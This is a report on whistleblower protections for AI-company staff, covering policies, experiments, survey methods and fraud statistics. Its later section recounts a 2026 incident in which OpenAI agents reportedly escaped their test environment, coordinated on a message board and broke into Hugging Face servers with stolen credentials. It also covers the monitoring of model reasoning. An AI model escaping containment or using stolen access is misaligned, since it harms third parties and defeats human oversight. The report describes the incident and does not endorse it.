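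Employees with unsold equity also have a reason to keep quiet even if they don't fear retaliation. If an employee's disclosure leads to an expensive investigation, the company's value may fall, and the employee's savings with it. No whistleblower law compensates for that loss. A stock market listing would reduce the problem once employees can sell their shares, though companies commonly make them wait several months.

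### What published policies promise

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but several companies had already described one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, includes an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. Microsoft's 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework* lets employees report concerns about AI through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wish. Google and Meta have general reporting lines for breaches of their codes of conduct. As listed companies, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent must accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, but that legal duty doesn't extend to complaints about dangerous models.

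The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed staff to tell the executive responsible for the policy, anonymously, that the company was not following it. Reports about that executive's own conduct could go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns, and not to hide the existence of such a clause. These commitments address much of what went wrong at OpenAI. xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* is narrower, referring to protection for employees who alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety. That offers little reassurance to an employee who notices a slower problem, such as safety tests becoming less thorough with each release.

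The companies differ less over who investigates. An internal report normally goes to people the company employs or appoints, and they may answer to the executives whose decision the employee is questioning. This is a bigger problem when the complaint is about a release the chief executive has approved than when it is about one careless manager. The 2024 letter proposed including an outside organisation to address complaints about such releases.

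Independent ratings suggest that outsiders have little information for judging AI companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 that only one of seven developers had published its whistleblowing policy in full. This was OpenAI, which did so after the scandal over its exit papers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

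Those scores cover risk management as a whole, not whistleblowing policies specifically, but some criteria bear on whether anyone independent would examine a report. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check the work of teams they don't belong to. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, compared with a median of 20%, so most could improve a good deal by copying one another.

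Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company could score high because its lawyers drafted its commitments well, or low because it has not described its good procedures.

A reporting channel reveals little about an employer's other arrangements. Google had internal channels for safety concerns while its contracts banned criticism for life, and nobody could have learned of the ban by reading about the channels. At OpenAI, too, the important terms were in private documents. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust its policy could publish its standard employment and exit agreements, along with how many reports it receives each year, how many it upholds, and how many of the people who made them still work there a year later. If the numbers are so small that they might identify someone, it could combine several years.

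## Experiments on reporting wrongdoing

Experiments can help show whether a policy makes employees more willing to report, which outsiders cannot tell from the published text. Researchers assign people to different rules at random, so differences in behaviour should come from the rules and not from differences between the people under them. In a laboratory, researchers also know who did wrong, so they can count false reports and undetected offences, which is almost impossible in a real company.

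### Protection and false reports

Mechtenberg and colleagues recruited 648 people, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, for a game with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which harmed the bystander. The employee could ask the prosecutor to investigate, whether or not the employer had broken the rule. An investigation always uncovered the truth, and a guilty employer lost 60 points. At the end of each round the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing. About half the employees were less productive than their replacements would be, so employers had a reason to dismiss them even if they had not asked for an investigation.

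Some groups played without any protection. In others, the employer could not dismiss an employee who had made a report, true or false.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
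| More productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Share of wrongdoing that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protecting whistleblowers led to more true reports, but false reports rose much more steeply, especially among employees who could keep their jobs only by reporting. Prosecutors then investigated fewer reports, so more wrongdoing went undetected even though employees reported more of it. Employers did not break the rule any less often.

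The prosecutors had some reason to investigate reports less often when whistleblowers were protected. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer or ignoring a guilty one, and 10 for catching a guilty one. Investigating a report was therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it was true exceeded two thirds. Reports met that threshold only when whistleblowers had no protection.

False reports are only part of the explanation. In one of another pair of games, an employee who reported kept the job only if the prosecutor investigated. In the other, the investigation also had to confirm the wrongdoing. Requiring confirmation cut false reports among less productive employees from 72% to 19% and hardly changed the number of true reports. The share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%, yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports under both rules. They may have trusted employees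 less once a report could save someone's job. A regulator that receives reports from AI staff could make the same mistake, and might avoid it by tracking how many earlier reports turned out to be true.

These results favor protecting only confirmed reports, but they come from a game in which investigations took seconds and never failed. Mechtenberg and colleagues warn against copying the rule, and mention a German nurse whose dismissal several courts upheld before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in the nurse's favor. Confirming a warning that an AI model is dangerous would be even harder, because the model may not cause harm for years, if ever.

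The results were better when the researchers made replacements no more productive than the weaker employees. Employers then had less reason to dismiss anyone who kept quiet, and without protection only 5–6% of employees reported an innocent employer. Protection nearly doubled reports of real wrongdoing, from about 50% to over 90%, and employers paired with less productive employees broke the rule less often (32% of the time instead of 50%). A developer that struggles to replace its researchers may resemble this game more than the original one. Protection still raised false reports to 61% among less productive employees and 48% among the others. Real workplaces would probably see far fewer false reports, because people who make false accusations there risk their reputation and future jobs, while the game had no penalty for them.

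### Rewards and public approval

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested whether money and public opinion affect reporting. They divided 471 students in California into firms, each with a manager and two employees, and a group of six who represented the public. A manager could break the law to double the bonus fund shared by the firm's employees, but each member of the public would then lose $1. An employee who reported this lost $2.50, and the manager lost $7.

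In some sessions, an employee who reported received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. In some, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's offence had cost them money. The table gives the share of employees who said they would report a manager who broke the law.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
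| Public unaware of the harm, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of the harm, faces | 18% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. Money and public approval worked best together, although critics of rewards often predict that payment will make whistleblowers look greedy and so make public approval less appealing. The reward made no difference when the public knew about the harm but could not react, and the researchers could only guess why. Each percentage comes from roughly 26 employees, so this one surprising result may not mean much.

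When the public did not know about the harm, the possibility of frowning faces seemed to discourage reporting, although this effect was statistically weaker than that of rewards. An AI employee whose concern is hard to explain is in a similar situation. For example, a tester who reports that a developer safety-tested an outdated version of a model may expect little public sympathy, and would probably value confidentiality more than someone who reports an obvious disaster.

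The students could report only managers who had broken the law, so the experiment did not test whether rewards attract false reports. They were also reporting a manager they had just met. Rewards can reduce reporting among colleagues, as Fiorin found in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan education ministry reported on each other's attendance. A payment can make reporting less appealing to people who dislike being paid to harm others. The same could happen at an AI developer, where an engineer who reports a careless team may well have friends on it.

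The stakes in both laboratories were tiny. A dismissed employee in Hamburg lost about €2.70, in a round that might not count towards the final payment. Protection was also perfect, because the employer could not dismiss a protected employee, whereas under real laws employees can usually only sue afterwards. These experiments are good evidence that a rule can increase reporting or make investigators less trusting. They do not show how many AI researchers would risk millions of dollars in shares, their careers or legal action to report wrongdoing.

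### Randomly altered answers

Employers can retaliate only if they have some idea who complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, modelled an informant whom a corrupt official can threaten. If the authorities act only after a complaint, their action reveals that someone complained. The authorities therefore need to make their action a less reliable sign of a complaint.

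Surveys can use the same idea. In a technique from the 1960s, respondents secretly roll a die and say "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the true answer is "yes". But a frightened respondent can ignore the die and say "no". In a safer method, the computer changes some "no" answers to "yes", for example a fifth of them, and never changes a "yes". Nobody who reads the records can then be sure that a particular person complained.

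The overall result is still easy to calculate. Suppose 100 employees answer and 20 have a complaint. The computer changes 16 of the other 80 answers, so it records 36 complaints. An analyst who sees only the 36% can recover the true share:

(0.36 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.20

Only 20 of the 36 recorded complaints (about 56%) are genuine. If just five employees had a complaint, the computer would record 24 complaints, of which about 21% would be genuine.

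*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compared these methods in the laboratory. Altering answers worked better than asking directly, as the paper's theory had predicted. The die worked better than expected, but the theory suggests this may not last in a company that repeats the survey, as people learn they can ignore the die. False accusations slightly but persistently distorted the estimates.

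*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test outside a laboratory. The researchers worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and interviewed 2,245 of its workers by phone, asking whether their supervisors had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Interviewers asked some workers directly. For others, the computer changed a fifth of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand.

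In the comparison group, where workers were asked directly in an ordinary interview, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. After correcting for the changed answers, the researchers found that the method raised each reporting rate by between four and five percentage points, which increased reports of threats by about 45% and nearly quadrupled reports of both physical and sexual harassment. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the question about a worker's team had a clear effect.

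Confusion could have produced extra complaints, since the average worker had less than seven years of schooling. The interviewers asked two questions to check whether workers understood the method, and about 9% got at least one wrong. When the researchers counted all those workers as having no complaint, the increases shrank only slightly. Workers might also have used the method to make false accusations, but those with enough schooling to take a supervisor's job were not consistently more likely to complain. Neither check proves that every report was true. The explanation of the method might also have increased complaints just by making the interviewers sound more trustworthy. Against this, workers who had heard it gave about the same answers as everyone else to a later, direct question about whether supervisors had obstructed requests for leave.

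At least one worker reported sexual harassment in 40% of teams, but a second worker did so in only 8% of those teams. A company that waited for two complaints before investigating would miss most cases. Safety problems at an AI developer may be less isolated, because several people often see the same test results.

### A safety survey at an AI developer

An AI developer could hire a university to ask its staff a few yes-or-no questions every three months, such as whether a manager had pressed them to shorten or skip a safety test. The university would run software that randomly alters answers, which the survey application safely-report can already do. It would keep the individual answers and give the board results for large departments only. Staff would have to trust the university to alter the answers as promised, so it would help if an outside expert could inspect the software.

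If the estimate jumped from 5% to 20% before a release, the board would have good reason to order an independent review of the tests, but not to punish a particular manager, since many of the recorded complaints would not be genuine. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first getting people to complain and then strengthening enforcement, without letting the authorities' actions reveal any more about who complained. For a developer, that could mean starting with modest reviews and giving the reviewers more power once staff trusted the survey.

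The survey works poorly in small groups. With a true rate of 20%, the random changes alone create a margin of error of about 3 percentage points among 1,000 respondents, 9 points among 100 and 28 points among ten. Rare problems are also hard to measure. If 1% of 1,000 employees knew of a concealed accident, the 3-point margin would make the result indistinguishable from zero.

The computer can reduce this error by choosing exactly 200 of the 1,000 respondents in advance and recording "yes" for all of them, instead of making a separate random choice for each person. The margin for the concealed accident then falls to about 0.3 points. But this gives people less protection if the records leak. If exactly two people in a team of ten are preselected, three recorded complaints prove that somebody really complained. With separate random choices, a team of ten in which nobody complained would still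 have three or more recorded complaints about a third of the time.

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau 2026) registers a larger trial in Bangladesh, with a target of 5,377 workers, to compare higher and lower rates of alteration. A higher rate hides complainants better but makes the estimates less precise.

An employee's protection also depends on what the manager already suspects. If the manager thinks an employee has a 5% chance of complaining, a leaked "yes" raises that estimate to about 21%. For an outspoken safety researcher whom the manager already considers 50% likely to complain, a leaked "yes" raises it to about 83%. The survey may therefore give the least protection to the people most likely to use it.

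A "yes" also gives no details. An engineer who has found a flaw in a test environment needs to describe it, and a computer cannot hide that description among convincing invented ones. An engineer who relies on the survey alone might also lose legal protection, because someone who can plausibly deny having complained may struggle to prove in court that they did.

The method is weakest when only two or three people know a secret. Suppose one member of a three-person team answers "yes" about a concealed accident and the other two answer "no". The computer has a 64% chance of leaving both "no" answers unchanged (0.8 × 0.8). In that case, if the records leak and the manager knows from a regulator's questions that someone on the team has talked, the only recorded "yes" will point to that person.

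## Statistics on whistleblowing in companies and surveys of AI staff

Employees who report wrongdoing at real companies risk their livelihoods, whereas students in laboratory experiments risk a few euros. Court files and government records show what happened to many such employees and to the companies they reported, but not the wrongdoing that nobody discovered. Most of the research covers financial fraud, which leaves more of these records than most other misconduct.

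### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that were dismissed or settled for small sums, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

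Employees exposed 17% of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The true figure for employees may be higher, because a journalist who received a secret tip could get the credit. The method counts only whoever started the exposure, so it excludes Sherron Watkins, widely known as the Enron whistleblower, because a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had raised the alarm earlier.

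Economists have used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which followed the Enron scandal, to estimate how many corporate frauds never come to light. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients, and after the collapse they faced new auditors and more suspicious journalists and investors. They had apparently been no more prone to fraud than other companies before then. Comparing how often old frauds were exposed at these companies and at others suggests that ordinary scrutiny finds about a third of frauds, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. The true share is probably lower, because the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds too.

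Employees were the first to expose about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If known frauds are a third of the total, employees expose about 4% of all frauds at large companies. This rough figure combines two different samples and leaves out frauds that companies stopped quietly after an internal warning. Still, an executive planning a fraud would have had little reason to worry that employees would expose it.

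Rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the American government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds there (about 7 of 17), compared with 14% in other industries (about 19 of 135). The healthcare figure is imprecise because it rests on so few cases, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, so the rewards don't seem to have attracted many false accusations.

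Legal protection had no such visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began protecting employees of listed companies in 2002, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. But the share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, which reduced everyone else's share. Among the frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share fell only from about 19% to 17%. With so few cases, a drop this small does not show that employees became less willing to report, but there is also no sign that the act made them more willing.

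### How companies and regulators respond

Whistleblowing can also change how a company behaves afterward. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had made whistleblowing complaints with similar companies that had no such complaints. Financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell significantly at the companies with complaints, and the effect lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint.

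POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* describes a sample of 317 listed companies where an employee had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. The employees complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, which also handles retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. The companies became more careful even though they had allegedly punished the whistleblower, so an employee can change a company's behaviour despite losing their job. The sample leaves out companies whose employees never complained to OSHA, perhaps because the companies had frightened them, so the average effect of speaking up may be smaller.

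Wilde's explanation, in Newswise, is that a complaint warns managers that the SEC or another agency may look at them more closely. The possibility of a complaint may have a similar effect. Chicago Booth describes research by the economist Lee on American states that introduced rewards for reporting fraud against the state. Companies exposed to these laws became about 7% less likely to commit accounting fraud, and the SEC's reward programme had an effect of similar size. If this is a relative reduction, a company with a 10% risk of committing fraud would have a 9.3% risk under such a law. Lee inferred fraud from unusual patterns in company accounts because nobody can observe it directly.

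Whistleblowers may also help authorities punish companies. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched 934 employee allegations to OSHA with cases brought by the SEC and the Justice Department. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) gives their estimates, which a few very large cases may distort.

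| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties for its employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentences | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

These differences do not prove that whistleblowers caused the heavier penalties. A serious fraud usually involves more people, and so more potential whistleblowers, but it would bring a heavier penalty even without a whistleblower. Call and colleagues also could not see whether the authorities had used what each employee told OSHA.

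The timing of the complaints matters even more for AI. In 135 of 148 cases, the employee complained to OSHA after the authorities had begun their inquiry, so only 13 employees (9%) might have alerted them to the problem. Most of the others could at best have helped prove a fraud the authorities already suspected.

### Reports inside the company

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of company reporting systems. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises an early version of the research. In that version, companies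 whose use of their systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. Reports to regulators did not increase.

A large number of internal reports probably means that managers are hearing about problems early enough to solve them. If it simply meant that a company had more problems, fines and lawsuits should increase too. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so a badly run company may not get the same benefit just by installing a hotline. If an AI developer says it has received no safety reports, its lab may be safe, or its staff may be afraid to report problems.

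The subjects of the reports suggest that a general hotline may receive few reports about AI safety. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, even though Sarbanes-Oxley had required companies to set up these systems so that employees could report accounting problems. A developer that tracked only the total number of reports might not notice that nobody was reporting dangerous models.

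### Dismissal, unions and rewards

Fear of losing their jobs keeps some workers from reporting real problems. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which mean that employees lose less income if they are fired. After these increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The rise in violations suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly false. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor relations between managers and staff, which supports the idea that fear had kept workers quiet.

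Unemployment benefits would make little difference to an AI researcher who might lose millions of dollars in shares. A fund that compensated whistleblowers for lost shares, or a promise of work from another organisation, would help more.

Workers with much less to lose often keep quiet too. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed workers in American shops and restaurants and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour law. Of those workers, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. Workers with a union were eight times as likely to complain to the government. Other differences between workplaces may explain part of this gap, but a union can tell its members where to report and defend them afterwards. Organising may therefore lead to more disclosures, as well as giving staff the means to strike.

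*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides the best evidence on cash rewards. It analyses more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. At different times, three federal appeals courts made decisions that raised the payout whistleblowers could expect, but only in their own regions. The paper compares courts bound by those decisions with courts elsewhere.

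Larger expected rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent about 36.5% longer investigating each one, and the share of lawsuits it joined and the share that ended in settlements each rose by about 3%. If the additional claims had been weak, all three measures would probably have fallen, because officials can reject weak claims quickly. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have reported the problem inside the company first. The results therefore showed neither the false claims nor the drop in internal reports that critics of rewards predict, though the outcome might differ for much larger rewards or for claims that are harder to verify.

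Whistleblowers said their employers ignored the problem in most cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. They reported being fired in more than a third of cases, harassed in about 16% and threatened in about 10%. Only 21% reported no retaliation. These are allegations in lawsuits, and people whose employers dealt with the problem had less reason to sue. Dyck and colleagues had found a similar rate of retaliation in a much smaller sample. Of 17 employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

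The long-term financial damage seems smaller than these figures suggest. In later years, the whistleblowers' incomes were about 7–9% lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of at most about $6,500 a year. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover more than 20 years of that loss. But Dey and colleagues estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who took a large pay cut without moving house would appear to have lost nothing, so the true loss may be greater. Of the 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could follow online, 52% found a next job at least as good as the old one, and 35% moved to another industry.

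A reward of $140,000 would cover less than 5% of the $3 million that the hypothetical engineer stands to lose. There are also only a few frontier AI developers, so an engineer whom all of them refuse to hire might have to leave the field. A nurse or accountant can choose from many more employers.

The SEC's programme has paid some people much more, but very unevenly. Call and colleagues note that only 34 people received awards between 2011 and 2016. In its 2023 financial year, the SEC awarded nearly $600 million, almost half of it ($279 million) to one person. An average of such payments would be a very poor guide to what an employee could expect.

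### Legal claims that fail

Many employees who filed whistleblower claims under Sarbanes-Oxley in its early years lost on technical grounds. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 claims, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Many of these employees may have had good evidence of fraud and retaliation, but their claims failed regardless.

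At most 600 of those claims, or 37.5%, survived dismissal, and some of them must have failed later, so the hypothetical engineer's 40% chance of winning would have been too high for an early Sarbanes-Oxley claim. Congress has since closed the gap in coverage for subsidiaries, so the old dismissal rate is a poor guide to claims made today.

Claims can also take too long to be useful. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate his complaint, and another three years passed before lawyers took his testimony. The 180-day limit in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would shorten the OSHA stage, but a court case would still take time.

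### What AI staff say about reporting

Wilson and colleagues also describe an anonymous survey of AI employees, which indicated that some did not know how to report a concern and others feared retaliation if they used the channels they knew about. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought telling journalists anonymously might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. A third knew of no government channel and believed using one would breach the company's confidentiality agreements.

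The third answer points to a problem that would be easy to fix. SEC Rule 21F-17 and other whistleblower laws often prevent such an agreement from blocking a report to the authorities, and employees who don't know this may keep quiet needlessly. Wilson and colleagues want the law to require companies to tell staff about their whistleblower rights. The fear of subtle consequences is harder to remove, because a manager can give a researcher duller projects or less computing power for experiments, and the researcher may never be able to prove why.

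The report quotes these answers without giving the number of respondents or any percentages, so readers cannot tell how common such views are. The quotations also support the report's argument for a new whistleblower law. The survey may exaggerate the problem if people with a grievance are more likely to respond, or understate it if the most frightened employees refuse to answer even anonymously.

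A larger sample would not solve this by itself. Suppose 100 employees of a developer with 5,300 staff volunteered for a survey, and 60 of them said they distrusted the company's reporting channel. The usual margin of error, about 10 percentage points, applies only to random samples, and these employees volunteered. The share of all staff who distrust the channel could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, because nobody knows what the other 5,200 think. It would be better to select 200 employees at random, try hard to get nearly all of them to answer, and publish the response rate.

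Survey questions should also distinguish employees who don't know how to report a concern from those who are afraid to. If most employees cannot name the person who receives reports, the company needs to tell them. If they can name that person but think a report would go to their manager, publicizing the process may discourage reports. It would also help to ask what employees did the last time they had a serious concern, because people often misjudge what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

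### From fraud to AI safety

Unlike fraud, many dangers from AI are not illegal, leave no records and have no regulator. But some misconduct at an AI developer resembles fraud, such as giving officials false test results, deceiving investors about safety or breaking a safety framework that California law requires the company to follow. The findings about fraud probably apply fairly well to such cases. A developer that lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract might be sued under the False Claims Act, and the employee who exposed the lie could receive a reward.

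They apply much less well to a release that is reckless but legal. The improvement Wilde found seems to depend on managers fearing an investigation, and they have little to fear from a regulator with no rule to enforce. The employee might still embarrass the company, but only if journalists and the public understood the danger.

AI developers keep detailed logs of training and tests, so their records differ less from those of other companies than it may seem. An employee could use these logs to prove that a company had concealed an accident, but it is much harder to prove that the next model will be dangerous. The evidence may also be scattered among employees. Wilson and colleagues note that ten more Boeing employees made their concerns public after another whistleblower there died. Each had seen some hazards, but because they did not know about one another, none could describe the company's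 failures as a whole.

AI developers also have fewer outsiders watching them. Auditors, short sellers, journalists and regulators exposed about half of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues attributed to people other than managers and directors. An outside evaluator with a few days of access to a model is a weak substitute for them. Employees may therefore supply a larger share of what the public learns about dangerous AI than about fraud, even if few of them speak up. Their silence would also do more harm, because many frauds end when the money runs out, while a dangerous flaw in a model may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

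Workplace safety is probably a better comparison for AI than fraud, because workers can report a hazard before anyone gets hurt. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, obtained more than one million tips to OSHA and note that tips lead to about 22% of its inspections. An inspector can check a tip about a missing guardrail by visiting the factory, but an official checking a tip about a dangerous model needs access to the model, experts to test it and a standard for deciding whether it is too dangerous.

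## Cases of disclosure at AI developers

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to contact with outside evaluators. An official checking a tip about a dangerous model would probably need help from such evaluators, who need employees willing to talk to them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and look for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on a message board,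 and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats, which cites The New York Times and is summarised in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers complain that OpenAI did not mention these warnings on August 31, when it answered an earlier letter from one of them, Greg Casar.

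In late October, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with new monitoring software, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The replay favored the software, because its engineers already knew what it had to catch. Still, the result suggests that the two employees were right and that slower, better-monitored tests might have prevented the attack.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

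Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Balesni was also trying to get several developers to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice any harmful plans in it. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

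The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

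A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of a September article in The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to limit such designs. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

OpenAI seems to have given Korbak and Balesni different reasons for firing them. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that he replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of his work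 with other companies, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case is about an executive's email, which she could read because OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She says that the IT department failed to end her access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also says the breach of trust went beyond what they had disclosed. A research leader's memo to staff praised their work and denied retaliation. But when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, the company did not answer directly,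 according to Bot Mutiny.

OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini's magazine, Fortune, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. This is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he was told, though both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI objected to his use of a private app and not to the conversations themselves. The use of self-deleting messages doesn't settle the matter, because they limit what a stolen phone reveals but also prevent an employer from checking what an employee passed on. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company some reason to be nervous.

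The timing looks bad for OpenAI because all three had posted in September in favour of slowing AI development or about safety concerns. However, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, according to the researchers' own letter. If the company wanted to punish that opinion, it could have punished hundreds of others. Something else probably set these three apart, such as their contacts outside the company, their prominence or a real breach of the rules. The explanation may also differ between them, and Wang's case in particular has little in common with the other two.

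OpenAI has not disclosed what information it says the three mishandled, who received it or which rule they are accused of breaking. The letter mentions a rumour about a memo shared at board level, and the three say they had no chance to respond because OpenAI never raised it with them.

A lawsuit could reveal much of this. Under California's contributing-factor standard, OpenAI probably could not win just by stating that safety was not the reason. But the researchers would first have to show that at least one of their conversations counted as a protected disclosure.

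### November and December

In a letter sent on October 29, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information and to answer 11 groups of questions by November 13. The questions included what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. According to the letter, OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the Democrats wanted it to keep those models on hold until independent oversight was in place. The letter is not a subpoena, so OpenAI can answer as vaguely as it likes. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which the Los Angeles Times reported on November 16, may reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over documents.

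The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end METR's work, but on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the arrangement much weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The agreements are hard to credit to the researchers' letter, since OpenAI said the day after the letter was published that it was already finalising such contracts. Public attention may still have made it awkward to leave METR out.

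### Why talking to evaluators is risky

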